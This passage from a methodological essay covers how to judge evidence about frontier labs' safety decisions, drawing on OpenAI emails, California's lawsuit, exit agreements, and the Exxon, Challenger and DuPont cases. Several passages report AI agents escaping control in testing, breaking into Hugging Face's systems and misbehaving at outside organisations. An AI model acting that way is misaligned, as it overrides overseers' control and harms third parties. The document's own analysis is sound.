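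The reporters saw the messages themselves, which makes this some of the strongest public evidence of how a frontier lab weighed safety against speed. The executives were writing to colleagues before anything had gone wrong. Their reply is hard to explain if release dates played no part in the decision. We can't tell from it why the dates mattered so much. The reason could have been a competitor, a promise to customers or the need to raise money.

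Another part of the story rests on weaker evidence. The two employees told the newspaper that the company added no security measures after their warning (*Business Standard*, 2026). They may be right, but the company could have introduced some without their knowledge. The public also hasn't seen the whole correspondence, and whoever showed it to the reporters may have chosen which messages to include.

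A researcher who wants to know whether OpenAI broke a promise would also need the text of whatever the company had promised about monitoring at the time. Without it, the emails show only that executives put the schedule ahead of a safety concern.

The report also helps to identify who made the decisions. According to Yang Liang's (2026) summary of the *Times* article for the Chinese news site DoNews, staff said that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, handled most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Brockman's and Stuckey's messages may therefore be more informative than Altman's. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster, and said that it had slowed some of its AI development.

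### California's complaint against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco.

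California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments while knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that its models had escaped, and had a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Bonta wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged conduct.

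A complaint is one side's argument. Bonta makes these allegations "based on information and belief", meaning his office believes them but does not claim to have witnessed the events. Lawyers risk sanctions for filing baseless allegations, but they are generally protected from defamation claims over what they write in a complaint. The allegation about OpenAI's culture is the most relevant to explaining its decisions and among the hardest to prove. Proving it would require evidence of particular choices that managers would have made differently if they had cared more about safety.

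Bonta's office has direct knowledge of what OpenAI told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the same complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them. A researcher would need to check how each figure defines an incident, because a company might disclose only those that affected someone outside it.

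Bonta's office says that OpenAI responded to its subpoena with a small amount of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. If this account is accurate, the state had received almost nothing that would show how OpenAI's managers made their decisions, because messages to outsiders rarely contain internal disagreements. The lawsuit may produce better evidence, since a court can order a company to hand over internal documents and require its staff to testify.

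Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two sides therefore disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated, and the subpoena, the company's answers and a list of what it withheld would do much to settle the question.

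### Sources by date, audience and penalty

The table runs roughly from records people make during a decision to accounts they give long afterwards. The penalties are those people would usually face under American law or in ordinary working life.

| Source | Date of creation | Audience | Penalty for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal emails and messages | During the decision | Colleagues | Usually none in law; possible discipline or loss of trust |
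| Incident reports under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Within days of discovering an incident | State officials | Civil penalties |
| System cards and risk reports | Around a model's release, or at set intervals | Customers, researchers, regulators | Damage to reputation; in California, civil penalties for materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Safety frameworks and explanations of changes | After the decision, often the day a policy takes effect | The public, staff, regulators | As for system cards |
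| Prospectuses | Before a sale of shares | Investors and the SEC | Investors' lawsuits; prosecution for deliberate falsehoods |
| Signed statements by former staff | Days to years later | Oversight bodies, journalists, the public | Damage to reputation; possible defamation claims |
| Unnamed sources in the press | Days to years later | Journalists and their readers | Loss of the journalist's trust; little else unless someone identifies them |
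| A government's complaint | After an investigation | A court and the public | Sanctions for baseless allegations |
| Sworn testimony | Often years later | A judge and jury | Prosecution for perjury |

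## Biases in the corporate record and how to correct for them

A company's record of a decision can be misleading even if every statement in it is true, because the company chooses what to write down, what to publish and who may talk about the decision. These choices usually favour some explanations of the decision over others. A researcher who knows which explanations they favour can correct for the bias without first deciding how honest the company is.

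### Which explanation each bias favours

*Favourable self-presentation.* Companies like to look careful, so their announcements tend to exaggerate the role of technical difficulties and new evidence and to understate the role of competitors and money. This mostly favours one of the six explanations, that a rule was unworkable. But which reasons flatter a company depends on the audience. A company addressing investors may prefer to look commercially shrewd, and one that wants its models to seem powerful has a reason to emphasise how dangerous they are.

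*Reasons supplied after the fact* make a decision look more deliberate than it was. A safety lead, a lawyer and a product manager may have agreed to the same policy for different reasons, but the announcement will probably give one reason they can all accept. Memories also drift towards the official version as people hear it repeated. Retrospective accounts are therefore biased towards Allison's rational-actor model and away from his models based on routines and bargaining.

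*Selective release* makes problems look rarer and the company more forthcoming. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) argues that OpenAI's record is an example. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced it. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers and have their own reasons for choosing such examples, but anyone can check the order of the two announcements. They also write that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about another incident, involving a German-language wiki. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had apparently known about that incident for months, so a researcher would want a dated record of when staff found out. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100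 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents, so a study written in August would have used a much smaller set of incidents.

Companies can also be selective about which research they publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* includes OpenAI's reply that it has expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. The accusation and the reply could both be true if OpenAI published more papers but held back unwelcome ones, so counting papers would not settle the dispute.

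*Legal privilege* lets an American company withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice, even from a court. This hides evidence that legal risk drove a decision. If managers withdrew a promise because a lawyer warned that someone could sue over it, outsiders won't see the messages that would prove this. If the remaining emails are about competitors, competition will look like a better explanation than it is. However, a company that withholds documents in a lawsuit normally has to list them, and the list may show, for example, that managers exchanged forty messages with the legal department in the week before the decision.

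The effect of deleted messages depends on who deleted them and when. Automatic deletion mostly removes casual remarks and leaves formal documents, which makes a company look more united than it was. Deletion after a subpoena is more suspicious. American federal judges can tell jurors to presume that lost messages were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only after finding that the party meant to keep them out of the case.

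*Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements* keep critics out of the record. Researchers therefore hear from too few critics, and those who still speak may be unrepresentative because they are unusually angry, brave or rich.

*Exhibits chosen by litigants* favour explanations based on character and personal conflict, because lawyers pick what will impress a jury. An angry text message is more likely to become an exhibit than a testing calendar, even if the calendar explains a delay. Critics' collections have a similar bias. Nolan (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", which two nonprofit watchdogs assembled from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. The collection is a useful index, but a claim in it and the newspaper story the claim came from count as one piece of evidence.

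*Anonymous sources* tend to favour their own side. They are often people who lost the argument, since the winners have less reason to call a reporter. But executives leak too, for example to prepare the public for a decision they have already made.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from shortly after the practice became public, dates it to at least 2017 and quotes the terms. Signatories also had to keep the agreement secret and accept liability for any damages if they broke it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On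 Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong about the risks.

Sam Altman apologised after the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the apology, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have existed. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

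Historians and courts give extra weight to *statements against interest*, admissions that harm the person making them. Altman's apology harmed him less than it might seem, because he admitted to inattention while denying the more serious charge that he had known about the threat to people's equity. An executive who had known would have had good reason to write the same thing, so the apology is poor evidence that he didn't know. It is much better evidence that the provision existed, because he had no reason to invent it.

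Vox then obtained documents signed by executives, including a letter from the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, that gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treats Altman's signature on company documents as a sign that he did know about the clause. The signature is stronger evidence than the apology, but chief executives sign many documents that lawyers have prepared. An email in which Altman discussed the clause would be much more convincing. In April 2025, a former OpenAI researcher, Todor Markov, declared to a federal court that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov's claim may be right, but by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a good reason to ask how he knew.

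On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from the standard version and to release people from existing ones (NBC Los Angeles carried the company's statement). The release excluded mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore describes it as covering a majority of past employees. The senior people a researcher would most like to interview are probably more likely to have negotiated mutual terms, and so to remain bound.

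Former employees did not all speak up as soon as OpenAI began releasing them from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. One former employee said the release email had lifted the ban on criticism but, as far as they could tell, not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so they wrote to the company for permission before saying anything.

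Several attempts to protect insiders followed. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Whistleblowers also took the matter to the securities regulator (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). In August 2024 Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman about whether the agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators. In May 2025 he introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law, and in June 2026 he tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill.

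California's Senate Bill 53 includes whistleblower protections, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Sayidali and colleagues write that the law protects safety disclosures only if they concern catastrophic risks, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who wanted to report that managers had skipped an evaluation might not be able to show a risk that large.

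### What silence is worth

Even former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI may be unable to say much. One who had moved to METR replied to the post that confidentiality agreements were a greater obstacle than the non-disparagement clause. The clause only matters for criticism based on public information, because anything a person saw inside the company is already confidential. The same person mentioned informal pressures, such as a lab becoming less keen to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts.

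The lack of insider criticism is therefore informative only in proportion to the chance that it would have reached the public. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a safety team objected to a release, and starts with even odds. If outsiders would have heard about an objection only 10% of the time, hearing nothing multiplies the odds of an objection by 0.9, and its probability falls from 50% to about 47%. If a court had released the team's messages, and an objection would have turned up in them 80% of the time, finding nothing would multiply the odds by 0.2. The probability would fall to about 17%. (Both calculations assume that nobody would invent an objection.)

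The post asked former employees who had no non-disparagement obligation to say so publicly, so that the silence of others would help readers narrow down who might still be bound. It called these statements canaries, after the notices some companies publish to say that they have never received a secret order for customer data, and remove if they do. The former employee at METR supported another idea, in which a lab marks certain public statements and lets staff anonymously attach caveats or contradictions that everyone can see. This person thought a pause commitment would be an excellent candidate. If staff trusted the system to hide their names, an unchallenged promise would be some evidence that they believed it.

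### ExxonMobil's papers and advertisements

The best-known attempt to measure the gap between a company's public and private statements concerns climate change. In 2015, journalists used internal documents to argue that Exxon had long understood global warming while casting doubt on it in public. The company accused them of taking statements out of context and invited people to read the documents for themselves. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) analysed 187 documents, comprising internal papers, scientific publications (peer-reviewed and not), and "advertorials", paid advertisements in The New York Times laid out like opinion articles. They recorded each document's position on whether climate change was real and human-caused, serious, and solvable.

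| Type of document | Acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 83% |
| Internal documents | 80% |
| Advertorials | 12% |

Of the advertorials, 81% expressed doubt instead. In general, the more accessible a document was to the public, the more doubt it contained.

V. Swarup of ExxonMobil published a critical comment on the study. A central objection was that it treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, although they were separate until 1999. Much of the science came from Exxon, while many of the advertorials came from Mobil. If so, the figures might show two companies disagreeing without either contradicting itself. Supran and Oreskes defended their conclusion in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020) and published an addendum that year with further documents. They argued that Mobil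 had also taken part in mainstream climate research while its advertisements disputed the science, and that the merged company went on publishing doubt. This answers much of the objection, though it was a fair one. Researchers studying Google DeepMind also have to distinguish between its predecessors, because Google formed it in 2023 from two research groups with different histories.

Another weakness of the sample is that its internal documents were the publicly available ones that had led to allegations against Exxon, so critics' interests had already influenced the selection. The 80% is therefore a poor estimate of the share across all of Exxon's files. This is less of a concern for the scientific papers, because the sample also includes the publications that the company itself had put forward in its defence.

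The study is strong evidence that the advertorials poorly reflected what people inside the company knew, but weaker evidence of what any particular executive believed. Scientists wrote the papers and other staff prepared the advertisements. An executive might have read neither, or might have distrusted the scientists. To explain a lab's decision, a researcher has to show that the relevant knowledge reached the people who decided, for example by citing a briefing addressed to them.

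Labs' public statements may not be biased in the same direction as Exxon's. Exxon had a reason to make its product's dangers look doubtful. A lab might do that too, but it might also exaggerate a danger to impress customers, or exaggerate its safeguards to reassure regulators. A researcher should therefore compare what a lab tells different audiences before concluding which way its statements are biased.

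### Statements that would be hard to invent

When a company gives a flattering reason for a decision, it helps to ask how likely the company would be to say so if the reason were false. Lab X's statement that its framework needed more testing was weak evidence that this was the real reason. Suppose it had said instead that two named outside groups ran the same test in March and got opposite results. A company with a different motive could still say this, but it would risk being contradicted by either group. Details that other people can check make a self-serving statement stronger evidence, even before anyone checks them.

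Even records made at the time can be self-serving, because people who expect a lawsuit or a leak write with outside readers in mind. A manager may email the safety team for its views mainly to have a record of asking. Researchers can partly correct for this by finding out when the company first had reason to expect outside scrutiny and giving more weight to earlier messages.

A researcher can compare audiences, as Supran and Oreskes did, by collecting everything a lab said about one decision in the same few weeks to its staff, investors, regulators and the public. A reason that appears in all four versions is more credible if some of those audiences would have disliked it. For example, investors don't want to hear that a model will miss a quarter's sales because it failed a safety test. Differences between the versions are worth following up but don't by themselves prove deception, since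 a regulator and an investor may have asked different questions.

### Interviewing the people who decided

Interviews can fill gaps in the documents, but only if the researcher finds the right people. Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, argues against choosing interviewees at random, because random samples are meant for describing a population and process tracing needs the particular people who took part in the events. If eight people at a company of 4,000 made a decision, a random sample of 100 employees would have about an 82% chance of including none of them.

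Researchers can also choose interviewees by the positions they held, or ask each interviewee who else was involved. Asking can reveal an influential adviser missing from the organisation chart, but people tend to recommend those they get on with. A chain of referrals that begins with a dismissed safety researcher may pass through a dozen people who all share that researcher's view of the company, so it is best to start several chains in different departments.

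Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo, in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, recommend designing both the sample and the questions around the explanation being tested. For a lab that withdrew a pause commitment, a researcher would go through each step in the table of traces and ask who would have seen it. A product manager could say when the sales team first mentioned the commitment as a handicap, and an engineer could say when the tests began giving inconclusive results. Asking either of them "Why did the company do it?" is less useful, because they will probably repeat what they have read since.

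The order of interviews also matters. *Interviews in Process Tracing evaluations* (Camacho Garland, 2025) divides interviewing into three phases. In the first, the evaluator talks to a few managers and others who carried out a programme, and drafts a plausible account of how it worked. The second phase tests and revises that account, and the third makes the final assessment and settles any remaining questions. In a study of a lab, the people whose accounts suggested the explanation can't also be used to test it, so the researcher needs other interviewees for the second phase and should avoid telling them what the first group said.

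### When suspicion explains everything

A researcher who applies all these corrections can start to disbelieve anyone with a motive, but the people who know what happened nearly always have one, because they took part. A reader who dismissed the papers of Exxon's scientists because they worked for an oil company would have missed some of the most accurate statements about climate change that the company ever published.

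A thorough cynic can also fit any evidence to their view. If a lab publishes a worrying test result, the cynic calls it publicity. If it publishes nothing, the cynic says it is hiding something, and if it admits a mistake, that it is trying to head off regulators. Each of these might be right in a given case, but together they break the rule that the probabilities an explanation assigns to the possible outcomes must add up to 1. Someone who thinks that a publicity-seeking lab would publish the result 90% of the time has to accept that it would stay silent only 10% of the time, so silence should count against the publicity explanation.

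It would be easy to make this mistake about OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The company denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he had been told it was because of how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A company would issue the same denial whether it was punishing critics or had fired people for breaking its rules, so the denial barely helps to choose between the two explanations.

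Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, declined to take a side until more was known about what the researchers had shared and with whom. Bullock also pointed out, in remarks Nolan quotes, that California law protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. A lack of legal protection would not show that the firings were justified or that OpenAI's stated reason was the real one. Better evidence would be the text of the rule, the date it took effect, and what had happened to employees outside the safety teams who handled information in the same way. Retaliation would become much more likely if OpenAI had only warned those employees, and less likely if it had fired them too.

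## Two decisions outside AI: the Challenger launch and DuPont's exit from CFCs

Two decisions from the 1980s left much fuller records than any decision by a frontier lab. In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers had warned that the weather was too cold. In March 1988, the chemical company DuPont announced that it would stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer. Many people have attributed both decisions to money. The scholars who examined these explanations did not use Van Evera's four tests, but much of their reasoning can be restated in those terms.

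### Whether NASA's managers broke the rules

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, where the cold had stiffened the rubber seals. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had recommended against launching.

Most people came to believe that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled. In this account, Congress had underfunded the shuttle, so the agency relied on fees from commercial satellite companies, and more flights meant more fees. To protect the schedule, managers disregarded the engineers and broke NASA's rules by not passing the warning to their superiors. The presidential commission that investigated the accident identified some of their actions as rule violations.

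The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and at first she thought the Challenger launch was a typical one. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she changed her mind at the US National Archives, while reading an exchange between a commission member and a NASA manager. She realised that the commission had not understood the language NASA's staff used, and so had misunderstood how they made decisions.

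The commission had left more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors in the archive. They included the agency's rules, engineers' daily activity sheets, risk assessments, records of earlier launch decisions and over 9,000 pages of depositions. Vaughan used them, along with her own interviews, to reconstruct every stage of NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. She published the results in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and summarised them two years later in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*.

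The accepted explanation had to pass a hoop test. If the managers knowingly broke rules, NASA must have had rules against what they did. Vaughan compared the actions the commission had criticised with NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed the procedures, so the explanation failed the test. It also lost its main evidence of intent, because people who break a safety rule to meet a schedule presumably know they are doing wrong.

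This test doesn't rule out a weaker version, since managers can follow every rule and still take a risk they know to be unacceptable. To assess that version, Vaughan had to find out what the people responsible for the boosters believed before the accident.

### How damage to the boosters became normal

Boosters had often come back damaged from earlier flights, and NASA had kept flying. Vaughan explains this as the *normalisation of deviance*. People who repeatedly see results depart from their expectations find reasons to accept them, and then judge the next departure against the one they already accepted.

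At NASA, this happened through ordinary engineering work. When a booster came back with unexpected damage, the responsible engineers and managers treated the damage as an increased risk. They looked for a cause, usually found one specific to that flight, fixed it, and ran tests and calculations to check that the booster was still within safe limits. They then classified it as an "Acceptable Risk" and recommended launching. The next few flights often had no damage, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When a new kind of damage appeared, they assessed it against an analysis that already allowed for the earlier kinds.

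The warning signs that look obvious now were weak at the time. Nobody had flown a craft like the shuttle before, and its designers meant it to be reusable, so everyone expected to make repairs between flights. Most launches did not damage the boosters, and the damage that did occur seemed random.

The group's judgement then went to a *Flight Readiness Review*, a series of meetings in which people outside the group looked for flaws in its analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on the group for data about this part. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*. Specialisation, distance and the volume of paperwork can keep people from knowing what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. A House of Representatives committee similarly concluded that the reviews could not catch a design flaw that the group had already judged acceptable.

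Money still mattered in Vaughan's account. The group had growing doubts about why the boosters behaved as they did, but concern about cost and schedule discouraged it from stopping flights long enough to find out. Her explanation resembles Allison's model of organisational routines, except that these routines also influenced what people believed to be safe.

### The teleconference on the eve of launch

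Two weeks after NASA approved the Challenger launch, forecasters expected the temperature to fall to 22°F (−5.5°C) overnight, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Because of the forecast, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held an emergency teleconference to reconsider the launch.

Thiokol's engineers wanted to reach a decision before midnight, when expensive preparations would begin in Florida. To save time, they divided the charts among themselves and faxed them without reviewing them as a group. NASA's managers found errors that undermined the argument, and they challenged the engineers more harshly than usual. Thiokol's staff then left the call for a private discussion, in which the company's managers overruled the engineers.

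When Thiokol came back with a recommendation to launch, nobody at the other two sites knew that its engineers still objected. The engineers didn't know that people at those sites had been expecting to call off the launch. There was no video link, so neither group could see the other's reaction.

The engineers had the data to convince NASA, although several of them said after the accident that they had lacked it. Two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear relationship. The engineers who opposed the launch had every reason to make the same comparison but did not. This is hard to explain if managers were simply suppressing what the engineers knew. It is less surprising if engineers and managers had both become used to treating each instance of damage as a separate problem, although the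 engineers were also short of time that evening.

### Objections to Vaughan's account

The Thiokol engineers who had opposed the launch blamed pressure from managers. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, told the commission that NASA had in effect asked them to prove that launching was unsafe, when they normally had to prove that it was safe. During the private discussion, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer.

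Vaughan agrees that the pressure was real, and writes that NASA's managers intimidated Thiokol's staff, but she disagrees about how the pressure worked. In her account, cost and schedule had become such a normal part of the job that they influenced engineers as well as managers before anyone consciously weighed the options. For example, the engineers set themselves a deadline that no manager had ordered.

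This answers the charge that Vaughan ignored the pressure, but it does not establish the motives of Thiokol's managers. A manager could have obeyed all of NASA's rules and still reversed the recommendation to please the agency. The remark about hats supports that explanation more strongly than anything in the rulebook counts against it. Vaughan's case is strongest for the years of decisions before the teleconference and weakest for Thiokol's private discussion.

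Boisjoly's earlier warnings also fit poorly with an account in which the damage had come to seem normal. In July 1985, he wrote in a memo that a seal failure could cost lives. But the following month, Thiokol told NASA that it was safe to keep flying if technicians checked the joints for leaks. Together, these events fit Vaughan's picture of a group that was worried but kept officially accepting the risk.

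In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review essay on the book, Allinson objects on moral grounds that such an account reduces the people who made the decision to parts of a machine and makes the disaster seem inevitable. Vaughan would reply that explaining a decision doesn't excuse it. She writes that people must answer for the harm they cause, but that punishing a manager leaves the next one in the same conditions.

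The concept can also explain too much. Officials at Ford valued each life at $200,000 and calculated that redesigning the Pinto, a dangerous car, would cost far more than the accidents it caused. Scholars have often cited this as cold calculation, but Vaughan suggests that the officials may have been following the norms of their company and industry, and so may not have thought they were doing anything wrong. If written calculations and the lack of them both count as signs of normalisation, no document could count against it. A researcher who applies the concept to another organisation should say in advance what would refute it, such as private messages in which staff call a risk unacceptable while assuring their superiors that it is fine.

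### DuPont's reversal in March 1988

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, which it sold as Freon for refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and cleaning fluids. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont soon promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed that they were a significant threat to health or the environment. This was an if-then commitment, like those in frontier safety frameworks, and DuPont itself judged whether the condition had been met.

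In 1988, it changed that judgement within three weeks:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Three senators challenge DuPont to honour its promise |
| 4 March | DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, repeats the promise but refuses to stop production |
| Mid-March | The Senate approves the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to cut CFC production by half |
| 15 March | The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reports unexpectedly large ozone losses |
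| 24 March | Heckert announces that DuPont will phase out CFCs completely |

Heckert had told the senators that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. In his letter of 24 March, he cited the panel's report as important new information. The panel had found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6% in winter. Earlier models had predicted such losses only in the long term.

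DuPont's managers said science was their only reason for the exit. One of them, Dwight Bedsole, testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week. Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, told The New York Times that he was doing something important and that it felt good (quoted in Abbotts 1990, *Making of the Ozone Hole*).

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont was also pursuing its economic interests. CFCs had become a poor business. After the United States restricted their use in aerosols in the 1970s, producers had too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. The substitutes were also difficult to make, so only a few large companies would be able to compete. But customers wouldn't pay those prices while they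 could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs.

The company had begun moving in this direction two years earlier. In June 1986, two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began an internal assessment, which found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer. Steed also expected strict American regulation unless the industry acted first. Senior managers agreed that production should not grow, and in September DuPont publicly supported international limits.

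### What the timing can settle

Heckert signed both letters, so a change of chairman can't explain the reversal. The senators' letter can't have been enough by itself, because he first responded by refusing, but it may still have contributed. Company officials denied that it had, but they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter, when they visited senators to explain the new policy (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). The omission is straw-in-the-wind evidence that the letter had embarrassed them.

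People also claim that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were running out. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, says the CFC patents expired in the 1940s. Patents that expired four decades earlier can't explain a decision in 1988, so this explanation fails a hoop test.

The profit explanation alone doesn't show why Heckert refused on 4 March and agreed on 24 March, because low margins, expensive substitutes and the prospect of regulation had all existed since at least 1986. The panel's report is the most obvious change between the two letters, but not the only one. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone issue, places the Senate's approval of the treaty between Heckert's refusal and the report, and one of the three senators had scheduled hearings for the week after DuPont's announcement.

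Even if the report triggered DuPont's reversal, the timing can't show why. The report may have convinced managers that CFCs were dangerous, or that governments would soon ban them. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont's officials recognised that the findings would speed up regulation. DuPont would probably have acted within days on either belief, so the speed of the reversal has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

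Bedsole's testimony doesn't settle the matter either. The managers may not have discussed money that week because they had already worked out the commercial case in 1986. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company had realised by then that its future lay with substitutes, and in 1988 it only accelerated the change. A study that began with the senators' letter rather than in 1986 would miss that the company was already preparing to leave the business, and would find it responding to science.

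The date DuPont learned of the findings is also uncertain. McFarland was the panel's only industry member, so he probably knew much of the report's contents before publication. If he told Heckert before 4 March, Heckert refused despite knowing the findings, and it would be hard to argue that they changed his mind. If McFarland kept them confidential, the sequence fits the science explanation well. His messages to managers in February and early March would be much better evidence than the public dates.

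### Whether substitutes came before the decision

The explanation that DuPont acted for profit depends partly on how close it was to having substitutes to sell. The political scientist Ted Parson has argued that companies made the advances that proved the alternatives viable after governments had decided to halve CFC production, and that the threat of regulation drove them to do so. *lost in ozone again* (2011), a blog post on the dispute, reproduces Parson's comments and a reply by Roger Pielke Jr., who thinks the claim is greatly overstated.

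Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, points out that DuPont identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. He also quotes the head of the Freon division, who said in 1988 that there was "an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there". The remark shows that DuPont's managers knew about the commercial opportunity, but they may not have acted because of it.

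Much of the disagreement is about what counts as having a substitute. A company can patent a process without having a factory that can use it. DuPont had also stopped funding its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when the scientific case against CFCs looked weaker and the government was less interested in regulating them, and it resumed the work in 1986. When it announced the phase-out, it still thought alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

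DuPont therefore knew which chemicals might replace CFCs but could not yet supply them in bulk. This weakens the idea that it backed a ban because it had a substitute ready to sell. A commercial motive is still plausible, since DuPont only had to believe that it would be able to supply substitutes in bulk before its competitors could.

Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, compares DuPont's response to the panel's findings with those of other companies. The findings did not prove that CFCs had caused the ozone loss or require any particular policy. DuPont could have argued that the treaty's 50% cut was a reasonable compromise, as most companies that used CFCs continued to do. The German producer Hoechst endorsed an eventual phase-out only in December 1988. All these companies could read the same report, so the report alone can't explain why DuPont moved first. In Falkner's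 view, DuPont saw that regulation was heading towards a ban and wanted to influence how it happened.

Parson gives the science more weight. In *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), he links the spread of calls for a complete ban to new scientific findings from the year after the treaty. This is compatible with Falkner's account, since the stronger science could have led DuPont's managers to expect tougher rules.

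DuPont's later conduct suggests that "the company followed the science" is an incomplete explanation. In 1990, it resisted restrictions on HCFCs, substitutes that also damage the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs do. The following year, with its own substitutes further advanced, it took new scientific findings to the US Environmental Protection Agency and encouraged it to phase out CFCs faster. This is easier to explain if the company's interests affected which findings it acted on. But a purely commercial explanation has to account for the refusal of 4 March, when DuPont passed up an obvious chance to help create the market that this explanation assumes it wanted.

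The evidence best fits an explanation in which the panel's report determined when DuPont acted, while DuPont's economic position made a phase-out affordable and gave the company a reason to go first. On this account, the two rival explanations are congruent, because the causes worked together. The public record contains too little evidence to say whether either cause would have been enough alone.

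### Lessons for research on companies

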